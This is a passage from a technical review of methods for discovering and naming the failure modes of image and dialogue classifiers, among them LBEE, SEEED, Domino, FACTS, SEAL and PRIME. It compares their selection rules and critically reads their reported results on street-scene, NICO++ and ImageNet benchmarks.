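|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 800 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Easy set |
| Fog | 100 | 0.65 | 0.90 | Hard set |
| Tunnel | 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Easy set |

The mean entropy is 0.35 and its standard deviation is about 0.19, so the two thresholds are roughly 0.31 and 0.39. The mean score is 0.745, and a sentence qualifies for the target set if it scores below about 0.72. Fog and tunnels both qualify, and tunnels are far worse. But the method describes only the hard set, which contains only fog.

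A few uncertain tunnel images in the hard set might not help. Three of the four LBEE methods compare each hard cluster with the most similar easy cluster and favour sentences that fit only the hard one. If that easy cluster also shows tunnels, the comparison tends to remove "tunnel" from the description.

Something similar happened on ACDC with the entropy split. The three methods that compare against easy clusters failed to report night or evening, because the nearest easy clusters also contained such images. The fourth method, which picks the best-fitting sentences without comparison, reported both.

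Csurka and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two splits that need correct answers. One used pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, and the other used mean intersection over union. They list the sentences that the contrasting methods gained and lost when the second of these replaced entropy:

| Sentences about | Entropy split | Intersection-over-union split |
|---|---|---|
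| Night, evening, dusk | Missed | Found |
| Road barriers, rail tracks, motion blur, underexposure | Found | Missed |
| Fog, rain (narrowly outside the target set) | Usually chosen | Usually chosen |

Night reappeared when the true scores determined the split, so the entropy split had probably placed badly segmented night images in the easy set. The intersection-over-union split also clearly improved cluster coverage and the share of chosen sentences that name a failure mode. The share of the target set found was similar for all three splits, as one would expect if the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

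The measure behind that last figure counts every sentence equally, but night was by far the worst condition for the Cityscapes-trained network in the original *ACDC* tests, and a developer would surely rather learn about night than about rail tracks. The figure therefore doesn't show that confidence is as good as task labels. It is unclear why the better split lost four correct sentences. Wordings for darkness may have taken up the three places available for each cluster.

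On ImageNet, Csurka and colleagues use class labels throughout. They analyse each class separately, and their hard set combines images of the class that the model failed to recognise with images that it wrongly assigned to the class. Without the labels, the output would be hard to interpret. The sentence "An image of a water snake" could mean that the model overlooks water snakes or that it takes them for some other snake. A beach in the background may also affect the recognition of cows and of swimwear in different ways. The class names also supplied 1,000 of the 1,417 sentences in the sentence set. The claim to work without annotations therefore applies to the street scenes and to one of two analyses of the photographs with class-typical backgrounds, but not to ImageNet.

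### Starting from some known error types

Many developers already have a partial list of error types. A company may have sorted its chatbot's past failures into categories, and then a model update produces a new kind of failure. Petrak and colleagues use the term Automated Error Discovery for the task of recognising both known and new types. Their error types are faults in the output, such as ignoring the user's question.

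Formally, the set of error types $E$ has a known part $E^K$ and an unknown part $E^U$ with no overlap:

$$E = E^K \cup E^U, \qquad E^K \cap E^U = \varnothing, \qquad e = \mathcal{H}(T, W_T).$$

Each known type comes with a name and a definition. $T$ is a dialogue, $W_T$ is any extra material, such as a document that the chatbot had to use, and the function $\mathcal{H}$ returns the type $e$ of the error in the chatbot's last message. Training must not use any data from the unknown types $E^U$. If a dialogue's error belongs to an unknown type, the second part of the task is to define that type from the dialogues assigned to it.

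SEEED first uses the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 to summarise the dialogue in at most 250 characters, emphasising any error in the last message. The prompt omits the definitions of the error types so that later steps cannot learn to rely on their wording. Two copies of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, turn the dialogue and the summary into vectors, which a further layer combines. Training on the known types moves the combined vectors closer together for dialogues with the same error and further apart for dialogues with different errors. A clustering algorithm that allows partial membership then assigns each dialogue to a type. Llama writes a name and a definition for each new type, based on up to ten dialogues from the cluster, their summaries and three existing definitions as examples of style.

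Petrak and colleagues tested SEEED on three datasets with nine error types each. FEDI-Error and Soda-Eval contain synthetic dialogues, and ABCEval contains conversations between people and chatbots. They withheld two, four or six types from training, and the table shows the accuracy on errors of those types, averaged over three runs. The "best earlier encoder" is the strongest of three methods they adapted from research on recognising what users want.

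| Dataset | Types withheld | Random guess | GPT-4o | Best earlier encoder | SEEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDI-Error | 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| FEDI-Error | 6 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| ABCEval | 2 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| ABCEval | 6 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soda-Eval | 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Soda-Eval | 6 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

SEEED is well above chance everywhere, but its lead over the best alternative ranges from 0 to 8 percentage points, and in one case it is behind. On FEDI-Error and Soda-Eval it misplaces at least three in five errors of the withheld types. The high figure for ABCEval is based on very little data, since with two types withheld, the test sets of the three runs contain a total of only 25 dialogues with errors of those types.

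GPT-4o's results are surprising because it had more information about the withheld types than SEEED did. Its prompt defined all nine types and lacked only examples of the withheld ones. Part of the problem is that some definitions overlap. In FEDI-Error, "Ignore Expectation" and "Ignore Request" both cover a chatbot that fails to do what the user wanted, and the language models often confused such pairs. People in the Errudite study had the same problem with "imprecise answer boundaries". GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may apply such definitions better.

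Llama's definitions for the withheld types are often recognisable. Soda-Eval defines "Antisocial" as unsafe or inappropriate behaviour. Llama's version, "Disrespectful", mentions offensive language, derogatory terms and an aggressive tone. This is more specific but also narrower, since unsafe advice can be polite. For the withheld type "Attribute Error", Llama produced the same name and nearly the same definition as the dataset, which may have been in its training data. Petrak and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining data may have influenced SEEED's performance through the dialogue summaries, and it could also have done so through the definitions.

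SEEED also uses more prior information than the division into known and unknown types suggests. Petrak and colleagues curated ten summaries for every error type in each dataset as examples for Llama's prompts, apparently including the types they later withheld. The final clustering needs the total number of types, which a developer would have to estimate. Since every test dialogue ends in an error, the experiments measure how well SEEED sorts errors that somebody has already found, not how often it would assign an error type to a good reply.

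## Grouping errors before describing them

A single sentence can rarely describe several hundred badly segmented street photographs. Some show tunnels, some show night scenes and some are blurred, and the average of their vectors may not lie near any of these conditions. Csurka and colleagues tried to find a single description for the Indian street scenes by comparing the whole hard set with the whole easy set, and the results were very poor. Most methods therefore group the errors first and then describe each group.

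### What makes a good group

Eyuboglu and colleagues require that a group be coherent, meaning that its members share a property people can understand, and that the model do clearly worse on the group than on other inputs. In their experiments, "clearly worse" means accuracy more than 10 percentage points lower.

A group of inputs can easily be coherent without having low scores, or vice versa. In an invented example, a street-scene model has a mean score of 0.70. Its 200 photographs of empty motorways in sunshine clearly belong together, but the model averages 0.85 on them. The 50 photographs with the lowest scores average 0.15, but they include a tunnel, a smeared lens, a carnival parade and several mislabelled images, so the only description that fits them all is that the model does badly on them.

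A group that contains only errors has an accuracy of zero, whatever its members have in common. To tell whether a shared property is associated with errors, one also has to count the correct answers that have it, as with the distractors in Errudite.

### Building errors into the grouping

Ordinary clustering groups similar inputs whether or not the model got them right. One could add the model's loss on each input to that input's vector as an extra number. The loss is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding the loss often fails to isolate the hard groups, probably because the other numbers in the vector outweigh it.

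Their method, Domino, uses a mixture model instead. It assumes that every input comes from one of 25 hidden groups, and that each group has its own average vector and spread, its own distribution of correct labels and its own distribution of predicted labels. An algorithm adjusts these quantities to maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

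where $S_j$ is group $j$, $z_i$ is the vector of input $i$ in a joint embedding space, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction. Two inputs tend to end up in the same group if they look alike and the model treats them alike, for example if both are false alarms.

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the labels count relative to the appearance. Suppose a bird detector reports a bird in a photograph of an empty sky. Group A consists mostly of empty skies that the detector handles correctly, and the detector predicts "bird" for only 10 per cent of its members, compared with 90 per cent in group B. The photograph's vector is 100 times as probable under A as under B, and everything else is equal. With $\gamma = 1$, the photograph goes to A, which scores $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ against B's $0.9$. With $\gamma = 10$, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, A's score drops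 to $100 \times 0.1^{10} = 10^{-8}$ and B's to $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the photograph joins the other false alarms in B. A high $\gamma$ favours groups with many errors but makes the groups somewhat less coherent, and Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower it when the groups look incoherent.

Domino then keeps the groups whose correct and predicted labels differ most. To describe a group, it subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class from the group's prototype and returns the phrase that best matches the result. The subtraction keeps a group of birds from being described simply as "bird".

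Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with a known slice on which the model did badly. Domino identified 36 per cent of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its first-choice phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the type of slice. That is impressive given thousands of candidate phrases, but the top description was usually something else.

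A simple baseline that sorts inputs only by their correct and predicted labels beat the mixture model on photograph slices where the class was correlated with another attribute. These made up 520 of the 984 photograph cases. The baseline probably did better because a model that relies on such an attribute fails mostly where the attribute is misleading, so its errors already form the right group. However, sorting by labels alone can't name that group.

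Jain and colleagues avoid forming clusters altogether. For each class, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, train a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the flat boundary that best separates two sets of points. Here, the points are CLIP vectors of images the model got right and images it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to the boundary runs from easy to hard images. To describe it, they compare a specific caption $c$, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", with a general one $r$, such as "a photo of a person", and score

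$$w \cdot \frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r \rVert},$$

where $w$ is the direction and $c$ and $r$ stand for the captions' vectors. A caption scores at the hard end if the detail it adds points towards the errors.

In their main example, a classifier had to tell old faces from young ones after training on data in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33 per cent of the dataset but 89 per cent of the images that the separators marked as errors. Each class needs its own separator here because the hard cases are women among old people but men among young people, so gender would not separate correct predictions from errors if the classes were pooled.

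The separator's accuracy on unseen images indicates whether a consistent pattern exists. Clustering doesn't provide this check because a clustering algorithm returns groups for any data. Jain and colleagues also argue that scoring captions directly against the direction is better than going through the average of a group, as Domino does. In a test with 20 broad classes of five kinds each, they removed most training images of one kind per class. The caption for that kind ranked first in 80 per cent of the classes, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

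The paper acknowledges that the method finds only the most prominent failure mode of each class. If a classifier missed both white cats on grass and black cats on dark sofas, a single direction would either capture both failure modes imperfectly or miss one of them.

On chest X-rays, the method found an error pattern that the researchers had not planted. Among patients without fluid around the lungs, the separator marked many blurry, dim images as errors. These often came from examinations in which the X-rays enter from the front, whereas the clearer type requires a patient who is well enough to stand. Based on the percentages that Jain and colleagues report, the model was wrong on about 18 per cent of the front-entry images and 9 per cent of the others, so it still classified most front-entry images correctly.

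### Amplifying a bias before grouping

These methods all start from the errors a model happens to make. Yenamandra and colleagues argue that these errors may be too few to reveal, for example, that a large network relies on the sky to recognise aeroplanes, because the network may have memorised some of the aeroplanes pictured without sky. Their method, FACTS, therefore trains a deliberately limited model on the same data.

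The limit comes from strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that makes exceptions harder for the network to learn. The network should then classify mostly by background. Yenamandra and colleagues try several penalties and keep the one that makes the probability of the correct class vary most within each class. If half the aeroplanes get 0.95 and the other half 0.80, the variance is about 0.006. If the second half gets only 0.05, the variance is about 0.20, and parked aeroplanes stand out clearly from flying ones.

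FACTS then fits a separate mixture model for each class. The model resembles Domino's, but combines the CLIP vectors with the limited network's outputs for all classes. It can produce several hard groups per class, which is not possible with the single direction that Jain and colleagues use.

However, the groups describe the limited network. The network a company actually uses may do well on parked aeroplanes, in which case FACTS has found a risk rather than a failure mode. FACTS also requires the training data and several rounds of training, whereas Domino needs only the model's predictions on labelled examples.

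### Separating hard inputs before clustering

A simpler approach is to select the hard inputs and group them with a standard clustering algorithm. *SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) does this for models that classify reviews as positive or negative. It takes the 1 or 2 per cent of reviews with the highest loss and groups them with k-means++, which repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest cluster average and recalculates the averages. GPT-3 then names each group. It tended to give groups of more than 25 reviews useless labels such as "customer reviews", so *SEAL* splits the larger groups until they are small enough.

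Rajani and colleagues then measured accuracy on all the reviews in the evaluation set that matched a label, which is the right kind of check. One model was right on 95 per cent of Yelp reviews overall but on only 90 per cent of 574 club reviews, a gap too large to be due to chance. It was right on 72 per cent of reviews of waterfront businesses, but that means three errors in only 11 reviews. A random set of 11 reviews would contain at least three errors about 1.5 per cent of the time. A chance finding is more likely here because they reported a selection from many groups and measured accuracy on the same data that had supplied the errors.

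Some groups came from errors in the answer key. Reviews under labels such as "terrible food" were marked with the opposite sentiment, and the model had often been right. In a demonstration of the tool, a user noticed that the model did badly on reviews by customers who had expected a bad experience but had a good one. Such reviews can be about restaurants or dentists, so labeling them by topic would leave out the reversal.

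LBEE's grouping step works in a similar way but can do without correct answers. After the split by confidence, Csurka and colleagues cluster the hard set and the easy set separately with Ward linkage. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging two clusters until the desired number remains. At each step, it picks the pair $A$ and $B$ with the smallest merging cost,

$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert c_A - c_B \rVert^2,$$

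where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the prototypes. The cost is the amount by which the merger increases the total squared distance between images and their prototypes. For prototypes at distance 1, merging two clusters of ten costs 5, but adding a single image to a cluster of ten costs only 0.91. Stray images therefore tend to end up in larger clusters instead of remaining alone.

By default, Csurka and colleagues form 15 hard and 15 easy clusters for a whole dataset, or five of each when they analyse one class at a time. The method uses the easy clusters for comparison when it selects sentences. Ward linkage doesn't use information about why an image is hard, so it may group street scenes by their buildings or traffic when the real problem is the weather. This seems to have happened with the Indian street scenes, where the clusters were very mixed and didn't group images by weather.

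### Comparing the groupings on NICO++

Csurka and colleagues compared this split-and-cluster step with Domino and FACTS on NICO++, the dataset of photographs in which each class has a typical background. It has six classes and six contexts, and in the most extreme version the classes and their usual contexts are 95 per cent correlated in the training data. A good method should group the images that break this pattern by context, for example by separating waterways on grass from waterways in dim light.

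The score is precision-at-K. For each true group $z_n$, one looks at the $K$ most typical members of every group the method found, and picks the group whose top $K$ contain the most members of $z_n$. With $\hat z^K_{n}$ for those $K$ images and $N$ for the number of true groups,

$$\text{P@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|z_n \cap \hat z^K_{n}|}{K}.$$

Csurka and colleagues set $K$ to 10 and averaged the score over the five unusual contexts of each class, the six classes and three training runs. If seven of a group's ten most typical images show waterways on grass, the score for that true group is 0.7. The score measures only the grouping, not whether anyone could describe the result.

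The "unbiased" image set in the table contains every context equally often, and the "biased" one has the same imbalance as the training data. All scores are percentages.

| Correlation | Groups learned on | Tested on | Random | Domino | FACTS | Split-and-cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Unbiased | Unbiased | 33.0 | 52.7 | 68.9 | 55.3 |
| 95% | Biased | Unbiased | 33.0 | 17.4 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
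| 75% | Unbiased | Biased | 12.6 | 12.1 | 28.1 | 52.3 |
| 75% | Biased | Biased | 12.6 | 17.1 | 31.4 | 52.2 |

Random assignment scores as high as 33 because the measure uses the best of ten groups for each context. When learning from the biased set at 95 per cent correlation, split-and-cluster scores only 9 points above chance, and Domino scores well below chance. A developer who has no balanced data would also have to learn from a biased set. Csurka and colleagues suspect that their method had too few exceptions to cluster, since the biased set contains only two to seven images for each unusual combination.

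They attribute FACTS's lead to using the probabilities for all six classes. Most training images with rocks showed mammals, so the model gives a plant among rocks a high mammal probability, which indicates that rocks are present. Split-and-cluster uses only the probability of the class under analysis. FACTS therefore does best when its assumption about where the errors come from is true.

Split-and-cluster scores highest on the biased test sets, by more than 20 points at 75 per cent correlation. At 95 per cent it scores 66.1 to FACTS's 39.9, but these two figures can't be right as they stand. The formula divides by 10 even if a true group has only two images, so with the group sizes that Csurka and colleagues list, no method could score above 35. Either they calculated the score differently for small groups or the listed sizes are wrong.

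FACTS may also be better than the table shows. Csurka and colleagues ran its published code but could not reproduce the original paper's numbers for groups learned on biased data and tested on unbiased data, so they reported their own averages. The comparison is some evidence that simple clustering can compete with learned groupings, but clustering was clearly worse than FACTS on balanced test data.

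### Starting from tags instead of clusters

Examples that are close together in an embedding space don't necessarily share a property that people can name. Csurka and colleagues found clusters of ImageNet images in which even a person would struggle to say what the images shared beyond the object class. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) examined two sets of photographs labelled with attributes, one of faces and one of birds. Some images with many attributes in common were far apart in the embedding space, while some close neighbours had none in common. If the members of a cluster share no property, a method that must return a phrase will return one that fits only some of them.

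PRIME therefore reverses the order. A tagging model first lists what it recognises in each image, such as "grass", "white" or "zoo". The method then searches the combinations of up to four tags within each class. Let $A_T$ be the model's accuracy on the images that carry every tag in the set $T$, and $A_c$ its accuracy on the whole class. PRIME reports $T$ if at least $s$ images carry all its tags and

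$$A_T \le A_c - a \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{T \setminus t} \ge A_T + b_{|T|} \quad \text{for every tag } t \in T.$$

The first condition requires accuracy to drop by at least $a$, which was 30 percentage points in one experiment. The second excludes superfluous tags by requiring accuracy to rise when any one tag is left out, by at least 10 points for a pair of tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four. For instance, a classifier recognised 86.23 per cent of the apes in one collection but only 41.88 per cent of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch", and it did better on apes with only one or two of these tags.

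Images in each group share the same tags, so the groups are coherent to the extent that the tags are correct. The search can also find conditions that are hard only in combination. But with about 100 tags per class, there are roughly four million combinations of up to four tags to test. If a model is right on 82 per cent of a class, a random set of 30 images has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of a 30-point drop in accuracy. Most combinations match far fewer than 30 images, but enough may remain for some to show such a drop by chance. Rezaei and colleagues checked the combinations on images not used in the search and found similar drops. This is stronger evidence than SEAL's check, which used the same data that had produced its groups.

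Tags can also be vague. In one reported group, foxes in a zoo with the tag "white", accuracy fell from 81.96 to 35.29 per cent, but "white" could describe the fox or something else in the picture. PRIME also can't report low contrast if the tagger has no tag for it.

Rezaei and colleagues prefer to start with tags because they consider a trustworthy description more important than the shape of a cluster. The LBEE definition also starts from the sentences, but Csurka and colleagues' methods cluster first. These methods don't require a yes-or-no question about every image and sentence, and they can run without correct answers. Clustering is also an option for data such as brain recordings, for which no general tagger exists. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object to both orders because the words come from an auxiliary model with no connection to the internal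 workings of the model being tested.

For ordinary photographs whose correct answers are known, PRIME's order seems the better default, because one can check each description directly on new images. Clustering is more useful when the answers are missing or when the tagger's vocabulary probably omits the relevant condition.

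## Choosing sentences that fit the failures and not the successes

In the Indian street scenes, Csurka and colleagues show a cluster of images on which the segmentation model was unusually uncertain. The three sentences closest to this cluster mention rickshaws, road construction and a suburban scene. These descriptions may well be accurate, but they also fit many Indian streets that the model handles well, so a developer can't use them to work out what went wrong.

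Three of the four LBEE methods therefore look for sentences that fit a hard cluster but not a similar cluster on which the model appears to succeed. The clusters need to be similar to limit the number of possible explanations. If a method compared badly segmented tunnels with sunny motorways, the light, the walls and the amount of traffic would all differ, and any of them might be the reason for the errors. Well-segmented streets at dusk have more in common with the tunnels, so fewer candidate reasons remain.

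### Comparing sentences with clusters

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, turns every candidate sentence into a vector $s$ in the same space as the cluster prototypes $c$. The method measures how well a sentence fits a cluster by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(c,s) = \frac{c \cdot s}{\lVert c \rVert\,\lVert s \rVert},$$

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

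Even a sentence that fits well has a similarity far below 1, because models like CLIP place images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, a separation called the modality gap. Csurka and colleagues measured an average similarity of about 0.17 between their sentences and images. They chose 0.25 as the threshold $\tau$ above which a sentence counts as fitting a cluster.

The method then pairs each hard prototype with the easy prototype that has the highest cosine similarity to it. Several hard prototypes can share the same easy prototype, and even the closest match may be quite different.

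### Four selection rules

Let $h(s)$ be the similarity of sentence $s$ to a hard prototype and $e(s)$ its similarity to the paired easy prototype. Each method returns the $K$ highest-scoring sentences for every hard cluster, and the final output combines the sentences from all clusters. The methods differ in how they score sentences and which sentences they consider.

| Method | Score | Sentences considered |
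|---|---|---|
| TopS | $h(s)$ | All |
| SetDiff | $h(s)$ | Those with $e(s) \le \tau$ |
| PDiff | $h(s) - e(s)$ | All |
| FPDiff | $h(s) - e(s)$ | Those with $h(s) > \tau$ |

TopS, the baseline, does not compare the hard cluster with the easy one. SetDiff (set difference) removes every sentence that fits the easy cluster and picks from the rest those that best fit the hard cluster. PDiff (prototype difference) ranks sentences by how much better they fit the hard cluster than the easy one. FPDiff (filtered PDiff) does the same but only considers sentences that fit the hard cluster reasonably well.

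In an invented example, the hard cluster contains images of tunnels that the model segments badly, and the nearest easy cluster contains images of streets at dusk. Each method picks two of five sentences.

| Sentence | $h(s)$ | $e(s)$ | $h(s)-e(s)$ | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on the road | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 | TopS |
| Taken at night | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 | TopS, FPDiff |
| Of a tunnel | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.07 | SetDiff, PDiff, FPDiff |
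| Light reflections on the road | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 | SetDiff |
| Of a mountain | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 | PDiff |

TopS leaves out the tunnel because vehicles and darkness fit the cluster slightly better. SetDiff removes the first two sentences, whose similarity to the easy cluster exceeds 0.25, and selects the tunnel and the reflections. PDiff ranks "of a mountain" first because it fits the dusk streets even less than it fits the tunnel photographs. The phrase probably describes few of the tunnel photographs, since its similarity to them is 0.19, hardly above the average for any sentence and image. FPDiff excludes it because of this low similarity and selects the tunnel and night.

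SetDiff is sensitive to the exact threshold. If "taken at night" had a similarity of 0.24 to the easy cluster instead of 0.26, SetDiff would pick it first and drop the sentence about reflections. PDiff would still make the same two choices.

For vectors of length 1, the PDiff score equals $(c^h - c^e)\cdot s$, where $c^h$ and $c^e$ are the hard and easy prototypes. The score is therefore higher for sentences that point more strongly from the easy cluster towards the hard one. Jain and colleagues similarly score captions against a direction from easy to hard images. Csurka and colleagues note that, when they analyse one class at a time, PDiff is a variant of Domino that subtracts the nearest easy prototype instead of the class average. They consider TopS closest to FACTS, which uses no contrast and assigns each group a tag from a captioning tool.

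None of the four rules uses the model's performance directly. Performance or confidence only determines which images go into the hard and easy sets, so any difference between the paired clusters can produce a description. If the tunnels had more guard-rails than the dusk streets, "guard-rail" could rank highly even if the model segments guard-rails perfectly.

### Results on street scenes

For the street scenes, Csurka and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt segmentation model trained on Cityscapes. They used the 148 hand-written sentences, the entropy split, 15 hard and 15 easy clusters, and three sentences per hard cluster. The table lists three percentages for each method: the share of the chosen sentences that name a failure mode, averaged over clusters; cluster coverage; and the share of the target set that the method found.

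| Dataset | Measure | TopS | SetDiff | PDiff | FPDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Names a failure mode | 44 | 24 | 31 | 24 |
| ACDC | Cluster coverage | 92 | 25 | 45 | 57 |
| ACDC | Target set found | 20 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| IDD | Names a failure mode | 2 | 38 | 22 | 24 |
| IDD | Cluster coverage | 72 | 28 | 37 | 50 |
| IDD | Target set found | 4 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| WildDash 2 | Names a failure mode | 40 | 62 | 71 | 71 |
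| WildDash 2 | Cluster coverage | 83 | 55 | 64 | 66 |
| WildDash 2 | Target set found | 34 | 45 | 45 | 48 |

TopS has the highest cluster coverage on every dataset, as expected, since it picks the closest sentences. On the other two measures, a different method comes first on each dataset.

The best evidence for contrasting failures with successes comes from the Indian scenes (IDD). Only one of the 45 sentences that TopS picked for them described a failure mode. At least 20 of the 148 candidates did, so random picks would have been right more than one time in eight. TopS probably does worse than chance because it picks the most common content, and a sentence that fits most of the images can't have a hardness score far below the overall mean.

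SetDiff did best on IDD, probably because it removes such common content outright. Csurka and colleagues suggest that it is better at finding rare reasons for failure. But its sentences fit only 28 per cent of the images in their clusters on average, so a developer checking a description against its cluster would find that most of the images don't match.

On WildDash 2, the difficult driving images, FPDiff performed best overall. It found the largest share of the target set, tied with PDiff on the share of sentences that name a failure mode, and had the second-highest coverage. One cluster of night images shows why contrast helped. TopS described it with "traffic", "showing a sub-urban scene" and "vehicle on the road", while all three contrasting methods returned "taken at night" and "taken in the evening". PDiff's third sentence was "taken at dusk", so all three of its sentences describe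 roughly the same condition.

No method is clearly best on ACDC, the adverse-condition images. TopS has the highest share of sentences that name a failure mode, but this measure counts a correct sentence again in every cluster that receives it. PDiff found half of the target set with 14 correct choices, so the set contains at most 28 sentences. TopS found a fifth of the set with 20 correct choices, so those choices must be repeats of at most five sentences. A developer would learn about more failure modes from PDiff.

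The scoring also affects how the methods rank on ACDC. For a cluster of rainy images, PDiff chose "water on the road", "taken in a rainy weather" and "rickshaw on the road". FPDiff chose the same first two, but its third was "taken in a stormy weather". The target set for ACDC includes the rickshaw sentence, possibly by chance, but not the storm one. PDiff therefore gains a point for the rickshaw sentence, though most people would consider it the worse description of a rainy street.

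### When the easy cluster shares the condition

Contrasting hard clusters with their nearest easy clusters removed "night" and "evening" from the ACDC descriptions because the easy clusters also showed such scenes. For example, if "taken at night" has a similarity of 0.30 to the hard cluster and 0.29 to the easy one, SetDiff removes it, and PDiff and FPDiff score it only 0.01.

The entropy split was partly responsible, but the same thing can happen with a perfect split. Suppose a collection has 400 night images and 600 day images, and the model does badly on 300 of the night images and 150 of the day images. Night images are then three times as likely to be hard. The 100 easy night images can still form their own cluster, which would be the natural match for the hard night images, and comparing the two would remove night from the description.

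The methods miss night here because they compare what two clusters look like without measuring how often the model fails in each condition. In the invented collection, night images make up 67 per cent of the hard set and 18 per cent of the easy set, so a simple count over the two sets would identify night.

Contrast can still be useful here. If the partner cluster also shows night scenes, the remaining differences might be in street lighting or exposure. A developer who already knows the model struggles at night might find "with underexposure" more helpful than another warning about darkness. But someone relying only on the contrasting methods might never learn that night is the main problem.

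### Changing the number of clusters and sentences

Csurka and colleagues varied both settings on the Indian scenes. They first varied the number of sentences per cluster from one to ten. With more sentences, every method found more of the target set. The share of sentences that name a failure mode stayed roughly constant, except for FPDiff, which did best with a single sentence. FPDiff's cluster coverage rose with the number of sentences while the other methods' fell, and coverage levelled off at about five sentences.

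Csurka and colleagues also tried between one and 100 clusters on each side. Using more clusters again increased the share of the target set that every method found, most of all for PDiff. FPDiff gained less because it filters sentences by their similarity to the hard prototype. TopS relies on the same similarity and did very badly on these images. Csurka and colleagues consider 15 clusters a reasonable compromise between the measures.

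The increase in the share found is less impressive than it looks, because even random selection would find most of the target set with so many choices. Selecting ten sentences for each of 15 clusters gives 150 choices from 148 candidates, and selecting three for each of 100 clusters gives 300. A developer would also have to read a much longer list, and most of its sentences don't name a failure mode.

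Without clustering, the results were very poor, partly because a method then returns only three sentences for the entire dataset and so can find at most three failure modes.

### Photographs with planted correlations

Csurka and colleagues tested ResNet-50 classifiers on NICO++, using models trained with correlations of 75, 85 and 95 per cent between class and background. Unusual backgrounds are one likely reason for failures on this dataset, whereas the reason for each failure on street scenes isn't known.

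The first analysis covered all classes together, without correct answers. TopS again had the highest coverage, but at all three correlation levels it ranked last on both the share of sentences that name a failure mode and the share of the target set found. Either PDiff or FPDiff ranked first on each measure. For a cluster of images with vehicles among rocks, TopS returned "train", "train in the rocks" and "bus in the rocks", while PDiff and FPDiff replaced "train" with "train in the grass". "Train" alone is of little use to a developer here, because the failure comes from the combination of vehicle and background.

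PDiff's sentences fitted 7 to 11 per cent of the images in their clusters, compared with 17 to 21 per cent for FPDiff's. One PDiff description was "sailboat in the rocks", while FPDiff described the same cluster with "sailboat" and two sentences about water.

On the dataset with 85 per cent correlation, Csurka and colleagues also varied the margin $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.7 standard deviations below the mean. All methods scored lower as the margin grew, but FPDiff stayed ahead at every margin tested, so its advantage on this dataset isn't limited to mild failure modes.

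When each class was analysed separately using the correct answers, contrast mattered less as the correlation grew. At 75 per cent, TopS was last on both measures of failure modes. At 95 per cent, it found the largest share of the target set and tied with FPDiff for the share of sentences that name a failure mode. One likely explanation is that almost every unusual background causes errors after such one-sided training. Any accurate description of a hard cluster then names an unusual background, so contrast has little left to remove.

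### ImageNet and the limits of CLIP

TopS did best overall on ImageNet, where many classes are closely related. About 23 per cent of its sentences named a failure mode, compared with 18 or 19 per cent for FPDiff and 13 or 14 per cent for SetDiff, though PDiff found a slightly larger share of the target set than TopS. These results were nearly the same for three networks of different designs, so they probably depend more on the LBEE methods than on the classifier.

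Contrasting methods often fail on ImageNet because CLIP separates similar classes poorly. In an example from Csurka and colleagues, one hard cluster for the class "acoustic guitar" contains electric guitars and banjos that a classifier mistook for acoustic guitars. TopS returned "acoustic guitar", "electric guitar" and "banjo", which makes the confusion fairly obvious. But CLIP also scores "electric guitar" as a very good match for photographs of acoustic guitars, so the sentence ranks highly for the easy cluster too and the contrasting methods drop it. SetDiff instead returned sentences about a recreation room, a motel and a shed, and PDiff returned sentences about a dorm room, an indoor market and a storage room.

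The problem is smaller when the confused classes look less alike. For images that another classifier mislabelled as microwaves, PDiff and FPDiff kept "stove" and "dishwasher".

Contrast also works better when viewing conditions make the images hard to recognise. For churches that the classifier failed to recognise, TopS returned "dome", "church" and "taken in tower", which describe ordinary churches. SetDiff returned dim weather, dusk and night, and FPDiff returned dim, foggy and rainy weather. For a cluster of acoustic guitars that a classifier missed because musicians were playing them on stage, every method's output mentioned a stage.

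The methods also did badly on clusters that people would struggle to describe. None of them could identify the reason for the failure when a cluster mixed missed images with false alarms. For one "bathtub" cluster, TopS returned "taken in dressing room", "taken in house" and "blurry image", while PDiff's sentences mentioned a promenade, a street and an outdoor stage. Such sentences fit some of the images but don't explain the failure. A developer can't recognise these cases from the output alone, because the methods also return three sentences for a cluster that is easy to describe, such as one of tunnels.

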